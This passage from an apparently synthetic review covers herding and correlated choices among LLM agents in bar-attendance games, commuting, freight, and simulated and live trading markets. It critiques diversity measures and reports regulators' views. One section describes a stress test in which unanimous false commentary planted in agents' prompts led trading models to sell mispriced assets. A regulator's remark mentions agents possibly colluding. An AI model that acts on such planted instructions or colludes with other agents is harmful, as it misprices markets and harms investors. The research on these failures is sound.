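| fair coins | 50% | 2.80 |

If each agent decided by flipping a coin weighted to match the capacity, the figure would be 25.9%, almost exactly that of the risk-averse agents. The risk-averse agents reached this level without varied personalities, because the instruction to avoid crowds brought their demand down to about the right level.

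The contrarian prompt told agents to do the opposite of what they thought most people would do. A mixture of contrarians and conformists might balance, but three contrarians looking at the same attendance record can all predict that the others will stay home, and go themselves.

#### Mixed personalities

Mori and Johnson ran mixed groups as well, but they don't report a separate overload rate for them. The nearest thing is their sorting of all 154 agents by behaviour:

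| Type | Share of agents | How often they went | Longest wait for a place, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 35 rounds |
| aggressive | 27% | 59% | 11 rounds |
| conservative | 25% | 20% | 74 rounds |

An agent's personality influenced its type but didn't reliably determine it. Nearly three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and so were 52% of the contrarians. Only 58% of the risk-averse agents were conservative. An operator who labels three agents "optimist", "trend-follower" and "contrarian" could easily end up with three agents that go almost every night.

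Agents that behave differently can still overload the bar. Suppose the bar has room for one agent, and one agent of each type goes independently at the rate in the table. On average, 1.6 of them go, and the bar is overloaded 58% of the time. Two conservative agents and one opportunistic agent overload it 31% of the time. Three conservative agents overload it only 10% of the time, although about half the time nobody goes. The most varied of these three groups overloads the bar most often because its members go too often.

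### Flipping the final action

Some runs added randomness by reversing each agent's final choice with probability 0.15, while others relied on a temperature of 0.7. Mori and Johnson report that these reversals kept the actions more random, but give no figures for the effect on overload.

With forced flips, an agent that would have gone with probability q goes with probability 0.15 + 0.7q. If 100 copies all go or all stay at home, each half the time, attendance without flips is 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of 50. With flips, attendance is usually near 85 or 15, and the standard deviation falls to 35. A bar with 60 places is still overcrowded on about half of all nights.

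More frequent flips would reduce the swings further, but they would also pull every agent towards going half the time. When there is room for only one agent in three, this makes cautious agents go too often. Mori and Johnson suggest a better arrangement: a language model chooses the probability, and ordinary code makes the random draw for each agent. The swings then fall to the level of independent choice, provided the model picks a suitable probability and doesn't change it sharply from round to round.

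### Measuring whether agents differ

The effective-diversity scores above come from comparing the agents' records of going and staying. For each pair of agents, Mori and Johnson calculate the correlation ρ between the two records, and the score is

N² / (sum of ρ² over all pairs, counting each agent with itself)

Agents with uncorrelated records score N, and agents that always move together score 1. The optimists scored 2.98 out of 3, higher than the fair coins, yet overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds. Mori and Johnson recognise the problem. When all the agents go nearly every night, the correlations reflect only the few nights when one stays home. Forced flips make those nights random, so three agents that always decide to go, but have 15% of their choices reversed, will score close to 3 in a long run and overload the bar 94% of the time.

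If an agent goes every night, its correlation with the others is undefined, and Mori and Johnson set it to zero. Three agents that all go every night would therefore get the maximum score of 3.

The measure also counts the most useful kind of difference, taking turns, as herding. Suppose two pairs of agents alternate nights at a bar with two places, so that the bar is exactly full every night. Every correlation between agents is 1 or −1, so every squared correlation is 1 and the score is 1, the same as if all four agents always made the same choice.

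A better measure would compare what agents would do in the same situations. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, developed one for games where players choose between their own interests and the group's. They asked three models to write strategies with either a selfish or a collective attitude, then turn them into code. Because they could run the code as often as needed, they could record how each strategy responded to 5,461 possible histories. By this measure, three agents that always go are identical.

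The two attitudes produced clearly different strategies in some models and less different ones in others. The gap between attitudes, relative to the variation within each, was smallest for Gemini in all three games. Assigning the same two attitudes may therefore create much more policy diversity in one model than in another.

A personality can even remove variation. *THEATRON* (2026) tested whether language models kept to an assigned personality over a long series of trading decisions. The personalities did change the models' decisions, but when Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to be overconfident and traded Tesla shares, it chose to buy in all 102 decisions in each of the five runs. If a firm gave that personality to a thousand copies, they would all make the same trades, even though they would differ from the firm's other traders.

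### Different models, one message

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for naming different things, pairs of different models did much better than pairs of copies. Adding personalities to the mixed pairs did not improve their results further. Pairs that often agreed when no reward was at stake also tended to agree when they were supposed to differ, so an operator could choose which models to combine by first testing how often they agree without a reward.

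Predicting a partner's choice helps only if the partner is also competent enough to do its share. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a Qwen model divide up a task. When they replaced one copy with a Gemma model from another developer, every standard coordination method worked better. When they replaced it with a weaker Qwen model, none of those methods improved significantly, although the two agents were no longer identical.

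Models from different developers may also share weaknesses. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of models on hiring, peer review and programming, and found that mixing model families didn't remove the harm caused by similar judgements. Those tasks don't reward agents for spreading out, as a crowded bar does, so the result applies only loosely here. It fits the finding by Ezaki and colleagues that several models from different developers apply the same rule to an identifier.

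Nobody seems to have published a test of a mixed crowd that receives one shared message. In their commuting study, Ezaki and colleagues name this as an experiment still to be done. Their results for single models allow a rough prediction. If f is the share of drivers who take the road that was emptier the day before, the average travel time in minutes is

60 + 160·[(average f − 1/2)² + variance of f]

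Under the tip and warning, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all took that road too rarely. If each model kept its habits in a mixed crowd, equal numbers of the three would give an average f of 10% and a travel time of at least 86 minutes, barely better than with Claude drivers alone. The highest average f for any model and setting under the warning was 26%, so no mixture of them could bring the travel time below 69 minutes. Mixing the models can't raise the average to one half because they all err in the same direction.

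Mixing models could help more with the bare tip. GPT-5.4 mini with low reasoning followed it 69% of the time and Claude 26%, so a crowd with slightly more GPT drivers than Claude drivers would split about evenly on average. The split might still swing from day to day, as it did in the partly warned crowds.

Models may also behave differently when they interact with other models. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents forecast the price of an asset whose dividends justified a price of 60. The market price rose with the average forecast, and agents earned more the closer their forecasts were to the market price. This setting is crowd-seeking because agents earn more when they expect what the others expect.

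When the six agents ran different models, repeated runs of the same market ranged from steady prices to repeated bubbles, in which the price rose above 300. Bubbles sometimes formed even though only a minority of the models produced them when trading with their own copies. Some of the most advanced models forecast prices close to 60 in those single-model markets, but began to follow trends when grouped with trend-followers. Following trends earned them more and could make prices swing further. Models chosen for a mixture because they are steady may therefore not stay steady once trading starts.

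## Shared models in simulated financial markets

If traders use several AI models instead of one, some of the models' mistakes should cancel out, but fewer will if the models tend to make the same ones. Ross, So and colleagues calculated how much error remains when models share mistakes, and then let language models trade in a simulated market (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026).

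### The correlation floor

Ross and colleagues divide each trader's order into two parts. If an asset is worth 120 and sells for 100, the first part is the buying that responds to the gap of 20. The second part, the residual, is the rest of the order, such as a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. The residual moves the price for reasons unrelated to the gap, though it isn't necessarily a mistake.

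Suppose N traders have residuals with variance s², and the average correlation between two traders' residuals is r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of s² and N(N − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average residual:

[N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²]/N² = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first part shrinks as traders join. The second part, the floor, stays the same however many there are. (It matches the N² term in the earlier variance formula, which described a total instead of an average.)

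To estimate r, the researchers gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. The residual variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so r was about 0.48. With this correlation, the average residual of a thousand different models would have about half the variance of a single model's, compared with a thousandth if the models were independent.

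More capable models had more similar residuals. A regression explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs of models. Its predictors were the pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the two models shared a provider. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, and Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause.

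The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers list two models from each of four providers, so a panel of seven has only three pairs with a common provider, too few to rule out an effect. Averaging five answers also removed much of the sampling noise, so single decisions would be less correlated than these figures suggest. The researchers removed only the response to the gap, so some of the similarity between capable models may come from sensible reactions to the same trend or analyst report.

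The paper's appendix calculates the theoretical effect of mixing models. It splits the residual into a part that all traders share, a part that only traders with the same model family share, and a private part. If the first two have variances p and a, the floor is p + a for copies of one model and p + a/M for equal numbers from M families. Adding families therefore reduces only the second term. In the paper's market simulation, p arose mainly because all agents started with the same portfolio and so ran out of cash or shares at similar times. An operator could probably lower p by giving copies different starting portfolios, without buying another model.

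### Sound information and false commentary

The simulated market had one asset, a market maker who quoted prices, and a mixture of AI traders and "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through each run and fell to 90 two thirds of the way through. All the AI traders in a run used the same model and saw a noisy estimate of the true value. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value.

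Agreement did little harm here partly because the shared information was roughly right. It also helped that agents could choose how much to trade. A bar-goer can only go or stay, so identical thresholds turn the crowd's response into a cliff. Traders who buy more when the gap is wider respond gradually even if they are identical. If each buys λ units for every unit of the gap, and the price moves by δ times the average order, then

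next gap = (1 − δλ) × current gap

The gap closes for any δλ between 0 and 2, even if thresholds don't differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite responded most strongly (λ of about 1.51) and left an average pricing error of 1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, responded least (1.15) and left an error of 2.10. In a market where orders move the price more, a response as strong as Flash Lite's could overshoot.

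Ross and colleagues then added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. Mixed, generic commentary did no harm. In the other condition, all eight pieces falsely stated that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. An asset worth 120 would then seem worth 92 to 96, so agents sold it at 100 when they should have bought. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% under the mixed commentary.

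This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous, never stopped and included an instruction. It still shows a kind of failure that differing thresholds wouldn't prevent. If copies spread their thresholds evenly around a false value, the price settles near that value. Giving some copies an independent source of information would address the cause more directly.

### Spreading the rules that sell

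Thresholds matter more when agents follow a rule to sell at a set level. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) came closest to testing a spread of thresholds in a market. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI advisers that manage clients' money in shares of 20 large American companies, with price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The advisers are equations, not language models, although some of their settings come from measurements of real models. One of these settings is the correlation of 0.48 implied by Ross and colleagues' floor, so the two studies aren't independent on that point.

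The advisers buy and sell according to their views of individual shares, and many also follow automatic rules. Half use a volatility target, which cuts a client's shareholdings when prices become more volatile. Three in ten use a drawdown rule, which halves the holdings once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Kohli's main measure, tail liquidation, is based on how far the advisers' own trading lowers the share index over five days. It is the fall that only 1% of these periods exceed. In the runs below, the advisers manage 5% of the market.

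| Change | Tail liquidation | Clients' welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) | +0.03 |
| strong random noise in each adviser's views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 |
| trades staged over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 |
| limit on advisers' share of trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 |
| spread settings for the automatic rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 |
| staging, limit and spread settings together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 |

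The limit, which Kohli calls a participation breaker, applies when the advisers' trades exceed 20% of normal daily volume and caps them at 10%. The welfare figures are risk-adjusted averages, and the small ones are within the margin of error.

Spreading the settings alone achieved most of the reduction, and half as much spread still achieved 43%. But this change varied the volatility targets, the drawdown levels and how far back each adviser looked when measuring volatility, so some of the benefit may come from advisers no longer sharing one measure of risk. That is closer to giving copies different forecasts than to giving them different thresholds.

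The effect also depended on the rule. In separate runs, the advisers managed 10% of the market and all used the same type.

| Rule | Spread settings | Trades staged over five days |
|---|---|---|
| volatility targets | −65% (±20) | −19% (±14) |
| drawdown cuts | −8% (±12) | −34% (±17) |

Kohli's settings explain much of this contrast. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% of the portfolio when shares fall about 17%, while a client with 30% in shares loses that much only when they fall 50%. The drawdown rule has a single threshold, but clients hold different portfolios and so already reach it at a wide range of market falls. Varying the threshold as well therefore adds little.

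The volatility targets have no such natural spread. Kohli sets each target in proportion to the client's shareholding, so a client with 90% in shares has a target of 18% and a client with 30% has a target of 6%. Both portfolios reach their target when the volatility of the index is about 20% a year, close to its long-run average of 19%. The different targets therefore make everyone start selling at the same point. An operator who wants to spread thresholds has to check that they trigger at different levels of market movement.

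Both rules call for selling in a falling market, where spread triggers can also start a cascade. In Kohli's main model they seldom could, because price impact grows only with the square root of the advisers' net orders, so each extra sale moves the price less than the one before. When impact was proportional to sales, all three measures combined still reduced tail liquidation by at least 59%. Kohli doesn't report that test for spread settings alone, so the result provides little evidence of how they would perform in thin markets where sales strongly trigger more sales.

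Staggering decisions over time also reduced tail liquidation. Kohli compared the always-on advisers with older automated services with the same views that review each client once a month, on different days for different clients. The always-on advisers produced about one and a half to two times as much tail liquidation.

Kohli also replayed past crises with advisers managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the advisers deepened the market's fall by 8.6 percentage points, and the three measures together reduced this to 2.5, though with a wide margin of error. In the 2008 replay, the advisers sold early and bought back before the lowest point, which made the final fall slightly smaller.

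### Why varied views didn't calm the market

Using ten providers barely changed tail liquidation, although one company now has 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. With n the number of independent investors whose views would vary as much in aggregate as those of a very large group of advisers, Kohli shows that

n = 1/[(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

Here h is the share of variation in views that is personal to each client, c is the share of the remaining variation that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the views of millions of clients vary only as much as those of about two independent investors. Even if no two clients used the same provider (H = 0), the equivalent number of investors would be only about 3.5.

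Advisers' views mostly lead them to sell one company's shares and buy another's, which has little effect on the index. The index falls when automatic rules make advisers sell everything at once, and advisers with different models can follow the same rules.

Disagreement about individual shares can even make that selling more damaging. Suppose the price impact is the square root of net orders, and advisers sell one unit of each of two shares. If orders for both shares were balanced beforehand, each price falls by 1. If advisers had already bought one unit of the first share and sold one unit of the second, the first price falls by 1 but the second by only 0.41. Varied views remove the imbalances that strongly shared views create. When Kohli made impact proportional to orders, most of this pattern disappeared, which supports this explanation.

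Adding random noise to the advisers' views backfired mainly because it made them trade much more often. At the highest level of noise, clients turned over their portfolios 11 times a year instead of about once. The random trades largely cancelled out across clients, but each client still paid for them. The noise also left the selling rules as synchronised as before.

Provider diversity helped when only one provider failed. Kohli fed false, pessimistic information to one provider's advisers for five days and measured how far the index fell as a result:

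| Provider that received false information | Share of advisers | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| largest, at current consumer shares | 80% | 1.05% |
| largest, at current business shares | 40% | 0.67% |
| one of ten equal providers | 10% | 0.19% |

When every provider received the false information, the index fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% whether one provider dominated or ten were equal. This fits Ross and colleagues' result, since mixing models doesn't help when a false story reaches all of them. Kohli also recommends using diverse models to reduce crowding into particular shares, but the effect was small. Having ten equal providers reduced crowding by about 5% (±3) when advisers traded heavily on their views, and made no clear difference when they traded more cautiously. Making views more personal reduced crowding by 10% to 15%.

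### What copies did with live prices

Language models trading at live prices often converge on the same trades without communicating. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money to invest over seven trading days in October 2026. The agents ran on four models and worked in groups of ten, some isolated and others able to read each other's posts or notes. All 50 Claude Opus 5.5 agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSM, 46 on the first day. Five of the isolated Claude agents bought at the same price in the same second.

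Copies also chose the same thresholds when setting their own. In one Opus group, nine of ten agents wrote down 3.5% as the level of a credit-market indicator at which they would act, although no post in the group had mentioned it. In another, all ten moved their stop-loss prices for TSM to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. Agents in the second group could read each other's posts, and they also staggered some of their selling prices so they wouldn't all sell at once. An operator who lets each copy pick its own threshold may therefore get very little variety unless the copies coordinate to create it.

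Communication seems to have led agents to imitate each other, in addition to this common response. In isolated groups, between 14% and 53% of sales came within half an hour of a groupmate's sale of the same share. In communicating groups, the range was 40% to 91%, and each group's percentage was higher than that of the isolated group with the same model. Seeing a groupmate's new post had no detectable effect on that morning's trades, so Fayaz and colleagues think the agents were carrying out plans they had shared on earlier days. The experiment had only one group for each combination of model and communication, and its pretend orders couldn't move prices.

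*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day real-money trading contest in early 2026. Its 3,505 agents traded 12 speculative crypto tokens for their owners, and all ran the same Qwen model at temperature 0.6. Owners couldn't choose trades, but they could write a strategy and set five sliders, including one for risk and one for how often to trade.

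The copies still crowded. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same contest, reports that 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought one token within an hour. At the peak, 441 bought it in one minute. Each agent made a decision every four or five minutes, so this was at least half of the agents deciding in that minute. But more than half of all the active agents didn't buy the token in that hour. Nobody ran the contest with identical settings, so we can't tell how much the sliders reduced the crowding.

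Two other figures from the contest are weaker evidence about herding than they seem. Barton and colleagues count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. But agents took roughly 300,000 actions in 21 days, or about 100 every ten minutes on average, so ten sales could occur in that time without herding. Barton and colleagues also report that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute windows with both buying and selling. At about 50 actions per window, a window would usually include both even if most agents tended to trade in the same direction.

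User settings created lasting differences between agents in a second fleet, which Barton and colleagues ran from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money. On the day they checked, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same model. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in how much they borrowed to trade, and each step on the risk slider raised borrowing noticeably. The vaguer personality wording in the commuting experiment had no such clear effect.

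A shared screen had the opposite effect. These agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, along with other short rankings, and chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which just missed the list. Showing different lists to different copies would be a simple way to give them private inputs, but Barton and colleagues haven't reported testing this.

People who consult the same chatbot may also respond to news together. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. The drop shows that many investors rely on the tool, but not that it makes them trade in the same direction. The study also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

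### Mixed models, uneven orders

Most orders in a market can come from one model even when several models are trading. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, put five Llama, five Qwen and five Mistral agents in a simulated market and changed only the wording of company news. When a layoff announcement included an explanation, the Mistral agents traded at 75% of opportunities instead of 14%. Their share of orders at the announcement rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and total orders across the 30 simulated markets shifted from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

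Wording sometimes had a smaller effect on the balance of orders. Changing the text of an announcement about raising money greatly changed which models traded, but their buying and selling offset each other. A larger test with six other events confirmed that wording changes the mix of active models, although the exact text often determined which model became more active. Counting the models firms have installed therefore doesn't show how diverse their orders will be on a particular morning.

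### When prices and capacity respond

In a crowd-averse market such as freight, crowding has immediate costs. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents each hired one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three companies, and if the first was full, the load went to the next. Companies raised their prices when demand exceeded their capacity.

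On the first day, the most popular company received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite when they faced the same set of companies. The agents had five different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, but many still chose the same company on the first day.

The market then undid much of this concentration. In one run, the favourite's price reached its upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across runs, the three most popular companies' combined share of first choices fell from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% if agents chose at random. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended in about the same place. The researchers conclude that limited capacity caused most of the spread in choices and that prices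 determined how quickly it happened.

This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight and halved the shippers' gains from trade. It also depended on agents being able to try again the next day, which doesn't help an investor who sold at the bottom of a crash.

Mixing GPT, Claude and Gemini left the top three companies with 41% of choices, compared with 46% in the larger set of GPT runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing agents how much capacity each company had left cut the figure to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains. The display changed as companies filled up during the day, so copies with the same model and priorities saw different information depending on when they chose.

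### What supervisors have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when several AI agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In its November 2026 assessment, the Bank warned that such systems could amplify volatility and liquidity shortages, in which sellers struggle to find buyers.

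Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading agents that react in unison may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is considering ways to shut such trading down (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's policy committee, also raised the possibility that agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

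In its 2024 assessment, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national supervisors, emphasised the risks of dependence on a few model providers and of correlated market behaviour. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite this assessment when they argue that counting providers isn't enough. Ross and colleagues draw on a December 2025 report by the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers for the concern that institutions using similar models may behave more alike, become harder to supervise and rely more on unreliable outputs.

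These positions fit the evidence on shared information better than the evidence on provider numbers. Across 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that provider concentration did not help forecast tail liquidation. An index based on the advisers' total trading, public prices and estimated price impact explained 56% of the variation. Concentration is still worth monitoring because of the consequences if a dominant provider fails. A kill switch could limit a crash, but it would also stop agents that were buying. In Ross and colleagues' market, the AI traders improved prices as long as their information was sound.

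### Who would choose to be different

Even if variety benefits everyone, each firm may prefer the model that its competitors use. In an invented example, each of 100 firms can earn 0.5 more from the best available model than from one of its own, but shared use makes the market swing. When k firms use the shared model, these swings cost every firm (k/100)².

If all 100 firms use the shared model, each gains 0.5 and loses 1, so all are worse off than if nobody had used it. Yet a firm that switches back gives up 0.5 and reduces its own losses from swings by only 0.02. The total benefit is greatest when 25 firms use the shared model, but each of the other 75 could gain almost 0.5 by joining them. A single company running all 100 agents would bear all the losses itself, so it would use the shared model for only 25 of them.

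Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a related result in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021). As Ezaki and colleagues summarise it, welfare can fall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, because their errors become correlated. This can happen even if the algorithm is better than every alternative available to each of them.

The conflict is weaker in crowd-averse settings, where people benefit from choosing differently from others. People in the commuting experiment gained by taking the road that the copies avoided, and a trucking customer who skips the favourite is less likely to choose an option that is full. Freight platforms also have a reason to show spare capacity, because this helps their customers immediately.

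Selling rules are harder to vary between copies. Kohli's varied settings cost clients almost nothing on average, but two clients with the same risk tolerance would get different protection, and one would sell later in a crash. Kohli suggests that supervisors treat these settings as a matter of market-wide stability. A firm left to itself may instead give all its copies the same selling rule. Barton and colleagues calculate that closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved their second fleet's results by 0.39 percentage points per position. If every firm adopted that rule, copies that had bought at the same price would also sell at the same price.

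Managers may also copy each other to protect their careers. In Meng and Chen's model, a gradual increase in the pressure to do so can suddenly move the industry from varied methods to one shared AI approach. Analysts who rely on AI then lose some of their own skill, which makes independent judgement less attractive. Variety returns only if the pressure falls below the level at which variety first disappeared.
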